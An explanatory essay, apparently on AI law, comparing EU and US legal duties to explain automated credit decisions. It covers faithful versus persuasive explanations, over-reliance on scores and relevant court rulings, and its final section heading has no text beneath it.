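# Legal duties to explain automated decisions, unfaithful explanations and over-reliance

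## What is the dilemma?

A bank that refuses a loan because of a computer-generated score often has a legal duty to tell the applicant why. Similar duties cover other decisions made partly or wholly by software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, among others, a right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act, a duty in United States credit law to give specific reasons for a refusal, and a Colorado statute on consequential decisions that takes effect in January 2027. But an explanation can convince its reader and still misstate what drove the decision. It can also lead the employee who checks the system's output to accept a mistake.

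Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and the bank feeds some forty items of data about her into a model that returns a risk score between 0 and 1. The bank lends only if the score is below 0.5, a rule taken from the loan scenario in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts expect of explanations under European data protection law. Her score is 0.62. A bank employee sees the score on a screen, with a short account of how the model produced it, and confirms the refusal. The bank then sends the woman a letter with its reasons.

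The applicant reads that letter to find out whether the bank made a mistake and, if it didn't, what she could change. She may also expect the letter to explain more than a model can. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model may count a recent change of address against her only because people who had recently moved defaulted more often in the bank's past data, so the address change helps explain the denial but not her own creditworthiness.

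The employee reviewing the score reads the explanation on the screen before the decision is final, and has to judge whether this particular score should stand. An auditor or a court later checks whether the bank's stated reasons match what its model does, usually across many cases. Martens and colleagues note that regulators and auditors may want rigorous documentation, which conflicts with the simplicity other readers want.

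These readers also differ in how far their interests match the bank's. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a setting cooperative when everyone wants the same thing, as when a company builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. They call a refused loan adversarial. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has little incentive to give her real insight into its model. The reviewer works for the bank and mostly shares its interest in catching bad scores, so a misleading explanation shown to the reviewer is more likely to be an accident.

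### Faithful and persuasive explanations

A faithful explanation accurately reports what made the system produce a particular output. A persuasive explanation convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers often call persuasiveness "plausibility", and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many of their colleagues conflate it with faithfulness.

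An explanation can become easier to accept and less faithful to the model without anyone lying. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, describes a tree of yes-or-no questions forty levels deep, which a researcher prunes to ten levels so that people can follow it. The pruned tree is easier to accept but matches the original model less well.

In the case of the loan, all four combinations can occur:

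| | The applicant finds it convincing | The applicant does not |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The bank cites her credit card debt, which did raise the score, and she recognises the figure from her own statements. | The bank sends an accurate list of forty numbers, one for each item of data, and she can make nothing of it. |
| Unfaithful | The bank cites unstable employment, which the model never used, and she believes it because she changed jobs last spring. | The bank cites several recent loan applications, which the model never used, and she knows that she made none. |

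The unstable employment and the unreadable list are based on credit examples from Martens and colleagues. An applicant who receives the unreadable list can ask for a clearer one, and an applicant who reads about loan applications she never made has an obvious reason to complain. An applicant who believes the explanation about her employment has no such reason to question it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation is the model's real reasoning.

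Reading more carefully would not protect her. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly based its answer on. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People would do better with this system than without it because the highlighted punctuation would help them spot wrong answers, yet none of the highlights would reflect how the system reached its answer.

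An explanation can be faithful and persuasive even when the decision is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines persuasiveness as independent of both the explanation's faithfulness and the model's correctness. Suppose a credit register lists another customer's missed payments under the applicant's name. "Three missed payments" is then a faithful explanation of her score, and the reviewer will probably find it convincing, but the refusal is based on an error.

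Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases, instead of looking for a perfect one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the data that the explanation cites and checks whether the model still gives its original output. Another deletes the cited data and checks whether the output changes. If the applicant's debt and her missed payments would each have led to a refusal on their own, an explanation that cites only the debt does well on the first test, because the debt alone still produces a refusal. It does badly on the second, because the missed payments produce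 a refusal even without the debt. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's letter is faithful therefore has to decide what the letter claims about the model and defend that decision.

### What the bank can offer as an explanation

Many credit models are too complex for anyone to understand. A bank with such a model can add a post-hoc explanation, generated after the output by a separate method or a further request to the model. As Bordt and colleagues observe, the common post-hoc methods work with models of any complexity and do not require the owner to disclose the model. A bank can therefore keep its existing model and its trade secrets and still have an explanation to put in the letter. If the model is a language model, the bank can prompt it for reasons. The reply will usually read well, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that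 a fluent and coherent explanation may still miss the computations that influenced the output.

One common form of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input contributed to the output. For the applicant, it might show that her debt added 0.15 to the score, her recent move added 0.08 and her income subtracted 0.05. A bank can turn the largest numbers into a sentence such as "your level of debt was relevant to our decision".

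A counterfactual explanation describes a change in a person's data that would have changed the outcome, for example that a rejected applicant would have got the loan with 300 euros more income a month. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions under European data protection law and argued that it would help people contest them. But there are usually many true counterfactuals for a decision, and the bank picks which to send. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells a woman about income, job tenure and loan size, but withholds the equally true statement that the system would have approved her had she been a man.

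The bank could also replace its model with an interpretable model, one simple enough that its own rules or weights can serve as the explanation. For example, it could use a short table that assigns points for each missed payment and each year at the same address. The reasons in the letter would then come straight from the table. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this idea, but they don't take it on trust that a model labeled interpretable really is. Researchers had treated attention weights, numbers inside a language-processing network that indicate how heavily it weights each word, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

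### Relying on a score

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers on how people use advice from AI systems. It distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. A reviewer may distrust the scoring model but still confirm its scores, perhaps because they have no time to check them.

Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which takes some ability to tell them apart. A reviewer can have a good overall record without that ability. If the bank's model is right in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer who confirms every output will also be right in 95, but will catch none of the five mistakes.

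Automation bias, the human tendency to defer to automated recommendations, is one cause of over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had documented it well in aviation long before the current generation of AI, and that it is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of this tendency (European Commission, *Article 14*). France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that decision-makers may also reject a system's suggestions on principle, and that either this or blind acceptance can leave the outcome worse than if no human had intervened.

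### Where the two aims collide

The law requires the bank to explain its refusal. The easiest explanation to produce is usually a post-hoc text added to the bank's existing model, but such a text may be persuasive without being faithful. The bank can put more work into a fuller account, but that may make the person who reviews the scores more willing to confirm a wrong one.

That third link is the least secure. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives a reason to take it seriously in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says that explanation tools mostly clarify how a system handles routine cases and may not expose its limits in unusual ones, so a coherent explanation can make reviewers confident when they should be suspicious. But the experiment that the EDPS cites found harm from explanations that were limited and easy to read, which gives little reason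 to think that fuller explanations are the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations did not measurably change how often people overrode wrong advice. Detail can also lead people to rely on a model too little. Martens and colleagues describe a credit officer who receives attributions for twenty items of data, cannot interpret them, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. Whether an explanation increases over-reliance has to be tested for that explanation and its readers, and 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

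The chain of reasoning also doesn't account for who reads the explanation. The law usually requires an explanation to the person affected, here the applicant, after the bank has decided. Over-reliance mostly happens earlier, in the reviewer. In the AI Act, Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system in use, while Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation of a decision already taken. Even a persuasive letter to the applicant cannot make the reviewer careless if the reviewer never sees it.

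So the two aims conflict mainly when one text or tool serves both readers. This can easily happen if the bank buys a single explanation tool, shows its output beside the score, and lets the reviewer paste the same three reasons into the letter. Those reasons have to be short and clear enough for a customer, and they support the refusal, because a refusal letter doesn't have to include reasons to approve. The reviewer also needs the reasons to approve, along with any sign that the data are wrong or the case is unusual. The bank could serve each reader properly with two separate texts, but this would cost more.

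The texts still depend on each other after they are separated. If the reviewer really decides, a faithful account of the score explains only part of the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that when a system only advises, the person affected also needs to understand how the human used the recommendation, and that showing the recommendation was faulty may not be enough, since the human may have corrected for the fault. If the reviewer instead confirms every score, the account of the score explains nearly all of the decision, and the letter may be the last chance for anyone to notice a mistake.

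For the applicant, the counterpart of over-reliance is accepting a wrong decision that she could have contested. Contesting means arguing that the bank should reverse the decision because it is wrong, which is different from changing her own situation to get a better answer next time. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses public submissions on the subject, treats an explanation as necessary because people need some information about a decision to judge whether to dispute it. Participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) agreed, and one added that an explanation might show you that you had no reason to appeal. That avoids a pointless dispute if the explanation is faithful and the decision is sound. But the applicant who reads about her unstable employment, and remembers changing jobs last spring, will also conclude that she has no reason to appeal. She will not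 ask the bank to check its data, and somebody else's missed payments will stay on her record.

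## What does European law require an explanation to contain?

If the refused applicant asks for reasons, three European laws may entitle her to them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data and covers decisions that a computer makes alone. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers lenders that use automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness. The AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system, even if an employee makes the final decision. All three require the bank's explanation to be clear. It is harder to tell from their wording whether the explanation must also be faithful. The best answer so far comes from a dispute in Vienna over a phone contract that cost ten euros a month.

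| | Who may ask whom | When the right applies | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Anyone may ask the company that processes their data | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, and what the processing means for that person |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8)(a) | A consumer may ask the lender | The creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, with the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
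| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected may ask the organisation that uses the system | The decision uses the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in that person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements |

### The dispute over a right to explanation

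Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The European Union's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it (CJEU, 2023). A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

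Article 15(1)(h) also lets a person request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information without being asked, around the time they obtain the data. Article 12(1) requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and written in clear and plain language.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". The word appears in the preamble, where Recital 71 says a person should be able to "obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but create no duties alone. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR gives people no right to have an automated decision explained. The wording that Article 15 shares with Articles 13 and 14 supports their argument, because information that a company can give before making a decision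 can only describe how its system works in general. On that reading, the applicant could learn how the bank scores people but not why she scored 0.62.

Others disagreed, and in another 2017 article Edwards and Veale doubted that a right to an explanation was the remedy people needed. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU on the Vienna case, cited this literature in his Opinion. He concluded that the right exists, and the Court agreed.

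The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) holds that Article 15(1)(h) itself gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The judges cited Recital 71, but they also argued from the article's purpose that people cannot effectively exercise their right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. This answers the objection about general descriptions, but the right still applies only to solely automated decisions.

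### When a score counts as a decision

A bank employee confirmed the decision to refuse the applicant, so the bank could say that the decision was not solely automated. SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores, made a similar argument. It had passed negative information about a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, to a lender that then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she believed to be wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

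The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be the decision that Article 22 regulates, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumers with an insufficient score. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to tell OQ about the logic behind the score, and the lender generally could not, because it does not have that information. A faithful explanation requires knowledge of the model, so the ruling places the duty to explain on the company that has that knowledge.

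It also means that the prohibition applies to that company. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the exceptions, and the German court found only one that might apply, a national provision that allows the use of scores if, among other conditions, the data are demonstrably relevant and include more than addresses. The court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR. If it is incompatible, SCHUFA has no legal basis for such scores, however well it explains them.

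A bank that calculates its own score is in a different position because it has the model and can explain it. The judgment concerned three parties, so it does not directly settle this case. But if the bank's employees confirm nearly every score, an applicant can argue that the score decides the outcome, just as SCHUFA's did. If they often depart from it, Article 22 probably does not apply, and the bank may owe the applicant less under the GDPR than a lender with no human review would, though the other two laws make up much of the difference.

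Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of revisions to several EU digital laws. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. EDRi's assessment dates from the spring, so it does not show how that position treats Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament were to start once its members had agreed their own position. The present article applies until the two institutions adopt a new text.

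### An explanation that contradicted the decision

CK, the customer in the Vienna case, wanted a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic to her, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 the court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. The company had explained that it gave certain socio-demographic data about CK "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it arrived at her score.

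There were also strong signs that the company's account was false. The information it gave CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford ten euros a month. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the court's decision, ruled that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the judgment.

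CK challenged that ruling before a second Austrian court, which asked an expert what a proper answer would contain. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also give CK a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her. The court feared that without a way to check, a company could give incorrect information and the right would be worthless.

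The CJEU required less disclosure than the expert did. It held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the GDPR, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But a company must still explain its processing, however complex. It has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. If the Austrian court confirms that the two assessments of CK differed, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference and how it arrived at the assessment that led to her being refused the contract.

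The law is less clear on how much an explanation must say about the weight of each item of data. The Advocate General had advised the CJEU that an explanation should describe the criteria and their weighting, but the judgment does not repeat the point about weighting. It refers to which data the company used. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it is not binding. A bare list of data would still be risky for a bank, because a list hardly describes a procedure or a principle.

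The Court said that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, presents such information as part of what the company must provide, but the judgment only allows a court to accept it. The Court also assessed it for transparency and intelligibility, and did not say that one true statement about a change in income would describe the procedure a bank actually applied.

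The CJEU held that a company that considers the required information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austria may therefore not apply its rule that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Advocate General told the CJEU that people are not entitled to technical detail they could not understand without expertise. If he is right, conflicts over trade secrets should be uncommon, because this detail is usually what the company wants to protect.

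### Consumer credit and high-risk AI systems

The Consumer Credit Directive sets a much lower threshold for requiring an explanation than the GDPR. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes Article 18(8)(a) as entitling the consumer to an explanation if the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant could therefore claim an explanation from her bank even if its employee had considered her case carefully. The explanation has to cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. Member states have to write the directive into their own law, so the bank's exact duties depend on the national text.

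The same article limits what information the bank may use. Under Article 18(3), lenders must rely on accurate, relevant information about a consumer's economic situation, including her income and spending. If the bank faithfully reports that the applicant's recent move added 0.08 to her score, she can argue that a change of address is not part of her economic situation and should not have counted. A vaguer letter would give her no basis for this argument, so the bank has a reason to be vague.

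Article 86 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those used for credit scoring. It too covers decisions in which a human took part, and it entitles the person affected to an explanation from the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. An applicant refused credit because of a score the bank bought from an agency may therefore have to ask both companies for an explanation. The agency would explain the logic of the score under the GDPR, and the bank would explain what part the score played and which elements mattered most to its decision. The bank's explanation matters most when an employee makes the actual decision.

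It is disputable whether Article 86 covers ordinary credit applications, because under its third paragraph it applies only to the extent that other Union law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it is "not applicable in the case of credit scoring", because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides an explanation. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) give credit scoring as an example of an Annex III system and describe the Article 86 duty without excluding it. However, they don't discuss the third paragraph.

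The words "to the extent" favour a narrower exclusion than Górski's, under which Article 86 would still supply whatever the other laws leave out. For an ordinary consumer loan this may be very little, because the directive already covers how the automated processing affected the decision. Article 86 would matter more to a self-employed woman who wants a loan for her business. The directive would not help her because she is not borrowing as a consumer, and Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may not help her if a bank employee really makes the decision. Article 86 could then be her only route to an explanation, and she would lose it if credit scoring were completely excluded.

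Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Union adopted the AI part of the Omnibus, which made this change, on 29 June 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* had reported in April that Parliament and Council were converging on the December 2027 date. Delaying the duties on high-risk systems does not automatically delay Article 86, which grants a right to the person affected. A bank should check that article's starting date separately before assuming that it has until December 2027.

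Public bodies had to give reasons long before any of these laws. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes this duty in the right to good administration, and national law may require a tax office or benefits agency to give reasons however it reached its decision. Górski cites the CJEU's 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains*, where the Court recognised that AI can make it impossible to trace the reasoning behind a result and so deprive people of an effective judicial remedy.

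### Which words require a faithful explanation?

Most of the wording concerns whether people can understand the explanation. Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires intelligibility and plain language, the directive requires a "clear and comprehensible" explanation, and the AI Act requires "clear and meaningful" ones. The word "meaningful" is itself imprecise. The CJEU compared translations of the GDPR and found that the Dutch and Portuguese versions call for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish for significant information. It treated these meanings as complementary, but none of them explicitly refers to accuracy.

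The requirement of faithfulness rests on the phrase "actually applied". The Court adopted it based on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h), and the reasoning is sound, because a person who contests a procedure that the company never used wastes her effort. A letter that blames a refusal on unstable employment, when the model never used employment data, would therefore breach the GDPR however clearly the bank had written it. Describing a different logic does not explain the logic of an assessment, so the same reasoning ought to apply to the directive and the AI Act, although the judgment interprets only the GDPR.

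A bank may leave some things out of a faithful explanation. The Court summarised the Austrian court's question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive" explanation, but it did not use that word in its answer, which refers to relevant information in a concise form. The Court did not say how much a bank may omit before its explanation stops being faithful, or discuss whether a post-hoc explanation counts as describing the procedure actually applied.

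Sovrano and colleagues try to make such requirements precise enough for engineers. A legal expert among them coded the AI Act's explanation duties, and the team translated these into technical properties. They divide faithfulness into three properties. An explanation has no false positives if everything it cites influenced the output, and no false negatives if it omits only irrelevant factors. It is complete if it covers the model's full rationale. For Article 86, they treat the first two as mandatory but not completeness. They also require explanations to be short and stable (similar cases receive similar explanations).

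This interpretation looks stricter than the statute in one respect. Article 86 requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision, which implies that the bank may omit minor ones. A rule against false negatives would forbid omitting anything that influenced the decision. If all forty items in the applicant's file moved her score a little, the explanation would have to include all forty and could not be short.

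The team then rated ten common explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property. For each article of the Act, they took a weighted average of the ratings within faithfulness, robustness and complexity, with a weight of 1 for mandatory properties and 0.5 for partly required ones, and averaged the three results. Robustness here means stability plus resistance to deliberate manipulation. For Article 86, complexity comes down to how few items the explanation contains. The three methods with the highest overall scores come out as follows, on a scale where 1 is best:

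| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, which calculates feature attributions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors, which finds a short if-then rule for one case | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP, which builds rules with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Anchors' rules are so short that it gets a higher overall score than RuleSHAP, although it is less faithful and much less stable. The overall score is an average, so brevity can make up for a lack of faithfulness, even though the mapping treats both as mandatory. A bank that chose its method by this score could send the kind of clear but inaccurate letter that the law is supposed to prevent.

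The ratings also need caution. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft them and then revised every one against the research literature. They say the scores indicate which methods are promising but do not prove compliance. SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness applies to exact calculations, and they note that faster approximations can be less faithful. A method's rating also cannot show whether the letter to a particular applicant is true.

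### Who could find out?

The Advocate General advised the CJEU that the information must be complete enough for the person affected to verify its accuracy, and to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He also suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help her understand the decision. The Court agreed that there is a right to an explanation, but its answer does not include his verification requirement. On accuracy, the Court refers people to their separate right to see the data that a company holds about them. The company must therefore describe its procedure truthfully, but the person doesn't clearly have a right to enough information to check whether it did.

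CK noticed that something was wrong because the company told her that her credit was very good after she had lost a contract for having bad credit. If it had sent her a low score and three plausible reasons, she would have had nothing to compare them with. The procedure for trade secrets would not have helped either. It begins when a company says that it is withholding something, so a short, inaccurate explanation with no claim of secrecy would not prompt an authority to look.

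Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need from a company, and a court can appoint an expert, as the one in Vienna did. But somebody usually has to complain first, and the two cases suggest that complaining takes persistence. The German authority rejected OQ's complaint, and Vienna's city council accepted an explanation that contradicted the decision it was meant to explain. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after OQ complained and, in CK's case, more than five years after a court had already ruled in her favour. In both cases the CJEU only interpreted the law and left the national court to decide the dispute.

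The applicant's quickest check is to ask for a copy of the personal data behind her score. Article 15 of the GDPR gives her this right whether a machine or an employee made the decision. The copy would not show how the model weighs each item, so she still could not detect a false reason that fits her circumstances. But it would show three missed payments that were not hers, whatever the letter said about her employment.

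## What do laws outside the European Union require?

United States credit law explicitly requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to be accurate, whereas the European texts leave this to interpretation. US law requires less in other respects, since a lender can state each reason in a few words and doesn't have to tell the applicant how it counted against her.

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids discrimination in lending. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a manual from a federal bank regulator, lists race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age among the forbidden grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules that implement the Act, known as Regulation B.

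Requiring reasons supports the ban, because a lender that must name the factors behind a refusal cannot hide discrimination by saying nothing. Applicants also learn what lenders look at and get a chance to correct mistakes in their records. False reasons would defeat all these purposes. Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that the wording of Regulation B and the purposes of the law behind it require faithful explanations.

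### What the lender must send

If the refused applicant lived in the United States, her bank would have to notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires this adverse action notice to state the refusal in writing, summarise the ban on discrimination, and name the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance. The notice must also include either the specific reasons for the refusal or a statement that she has a right to them. If it includes only the statement, the bank doesn't have to give the reasons unless she asks within 60 days, and it then has 30 days to answer.

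The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The bank cannot just refer to its internal standards or tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score, so a letter reporting only her score of 0.62 against a limit of 0.5 would be true but insufficient. The bank also cannot give an incomplete application as the reason if it had enough information to make a decision.

The duty to give reasons applies whether a computer or a person assessed the application. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers every method of evaluating credit. A bank in the European Union may have to explain less under the GDPR if an employee really makes the decision, but an American bank must still give reasons.

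Regulation B also covers business credit, so it would help the self-employed woman whom the EU's consumer credit rules leave out. If her business had revenues of no more than $1 million in the previous year, she would have nearly the same rights as a consumer, except that the lender could tell her about the refusal orally and could inform her of her right to reasons when she applied. A larger business has to request the reasons in writing within 60 days.

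### Accurate reasons without an account of how they counted

The CFPB interprets these rules in official comments. Lenders have a strong incentive to follow the comments, because the Act protects them from civil liability for actions they take in good faith that conform to an official interpretation.

According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the refusal rests on a scoring system, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored. The letter that blames unstable employment would break this rule, because the bank's model never used that factor. The lender also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, so a letter that mentions the applicant's debt but not her missed payments would break the rules if the missed payments were also a principal reason.

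Regulation B requires a lender to give the actual reason for denying a loan, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repayment. The CFPB gives the age of a car as an example. In the terms of Martens and colleagues, the lender must give the reason for the denial but need not show why the applicant is a bad risk. The lender cannot substitute a more sensible-sounding factor, even though applicants would find it more convincing.

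Regulation B includes sample notices with checklists of common reasons. According to the instructions, which the regulations website CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender whose actual reasons are not listed must add or substitute them rather than tick the closest item.

But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may list "length of residence" in her notice instead of "too short a period of residence". It doesn't have to tell her how long would have been enough, or how much her recent move mattered compared with her debt. The CFPB also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A lender whose model uses forty items of data can therefore lawfully explain its decision in four short phrases.

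Regulation B requires lenders to give only the principal reasons for a decision. This avoids the conflict in Sovrano and colleagues' reading of the AI Act, under which an explanation must include every influence and also be short. But Regulation B does not define how much influence makes a reason principal, so lenders still have to decide which reasons to include.

Even a short notice can expose an error. Suppose the bank refused the applicant because of another customer's missed payments. It would have to name delinquent credit obligations as a reason. If she had never missed a payment, she would know at once that something was wrong, without needing to understand the model.

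A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), helps her find the source of the mistake. It requires a lender to disclose that it relied on information from elsewhere, such as a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB warns that disclosing these factors does not satisfy the ECOA. They explain the score, but the lender may have refused the loan for another reason, such as income. An American applicant may therefore receive two accurate lists of reasons, one for the credit score and one for the refusal.

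### Which reasons are the principal ones?

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for selecting reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, and in both the lender reports the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. One method uses the average among applicants who just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

Suppose a lender awards points for each factor, and an applicant gets 10 points for her payment history and 20 for her level of debt. Applicants who barely passed have averages of 25 and 30, so she is 15 points short on payment history and 10 short on debt. The averages for all applicants are 27 and 40, so by that comparison she is 17 points short on payment history and 20 short on debt. Payment history is the leading reason in the first comparison and debt is in the second, although her record and the scoring rule are the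 same in both.

If the letter lists both factors, their order hardly matters. The choice of method matters more when many factors could fill the four places, since a factor may be listed under one method but not the other. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either one. Two lenders could therefore use the same scoring rule, send the same applicant different reasons, and both comply.

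The problem also arises with a more complex model. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53 percent of the limit on her credit cards and other revolving credit. Her late payments counted against her most when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. When she was compared with those whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27 percent of their credit on average, her credit use became the leading reason.

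This is one simulated applicant, so it shows that the leading reason can change but not how often. The narrower comparison group also isn't one of the two that the CFPB describes, so a lender that used it would have to argue that its results were similar enough to those from the CFPB's groups. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for selecting reasons, and concluded that the rules and purposes of the notice support some of the bank's choices but leave others unresolved. A requirement to be accurate therefore rules out factors that played no part in the decision, but it doesn't always determine which of the remaining factors the applicant should be told about.

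### When an employee takes part

The source of the reasons depends on how the lender reached its decision. The CFPB's comments distinguish several cases:

| How the lender reached the refusal | What the reasons must describe |
|---|---|
| The application failed the scoring stage | Factors that the system scored |
| The application passed the scoring stage, but an employee refused it | Factors that the employee reviewed, even if the system had scored them too |
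| The score was in a grey area, and an employee then refused the application | Factors from both the score and the employee's review |
| An employee decided without a scoring system | Factors in the applicant's record that the employee actually reviewed |
| One fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal | That fact |

The applicant's bank is somewhere between the first and third cases, because an employee has to confirm each refusal. If employees always confirm the refusal, the model's factors explain the decision. If they weigh each application themselves, the bank is closer to the grey area, and the letter should also include what the employee considered.

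In the United States, meaningful human review gives a lender more to explain. A bank that lets its employees paste the scoring tool's reasons into the letter could therefore break the rule even if the tool is perfectly faithful to the model, because the letter would omit whatever persuaded the employee. To avoid this, the bank needs a record, made at the time of the decision, of what the employee looked at.

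### What changed in 2025 and 2026

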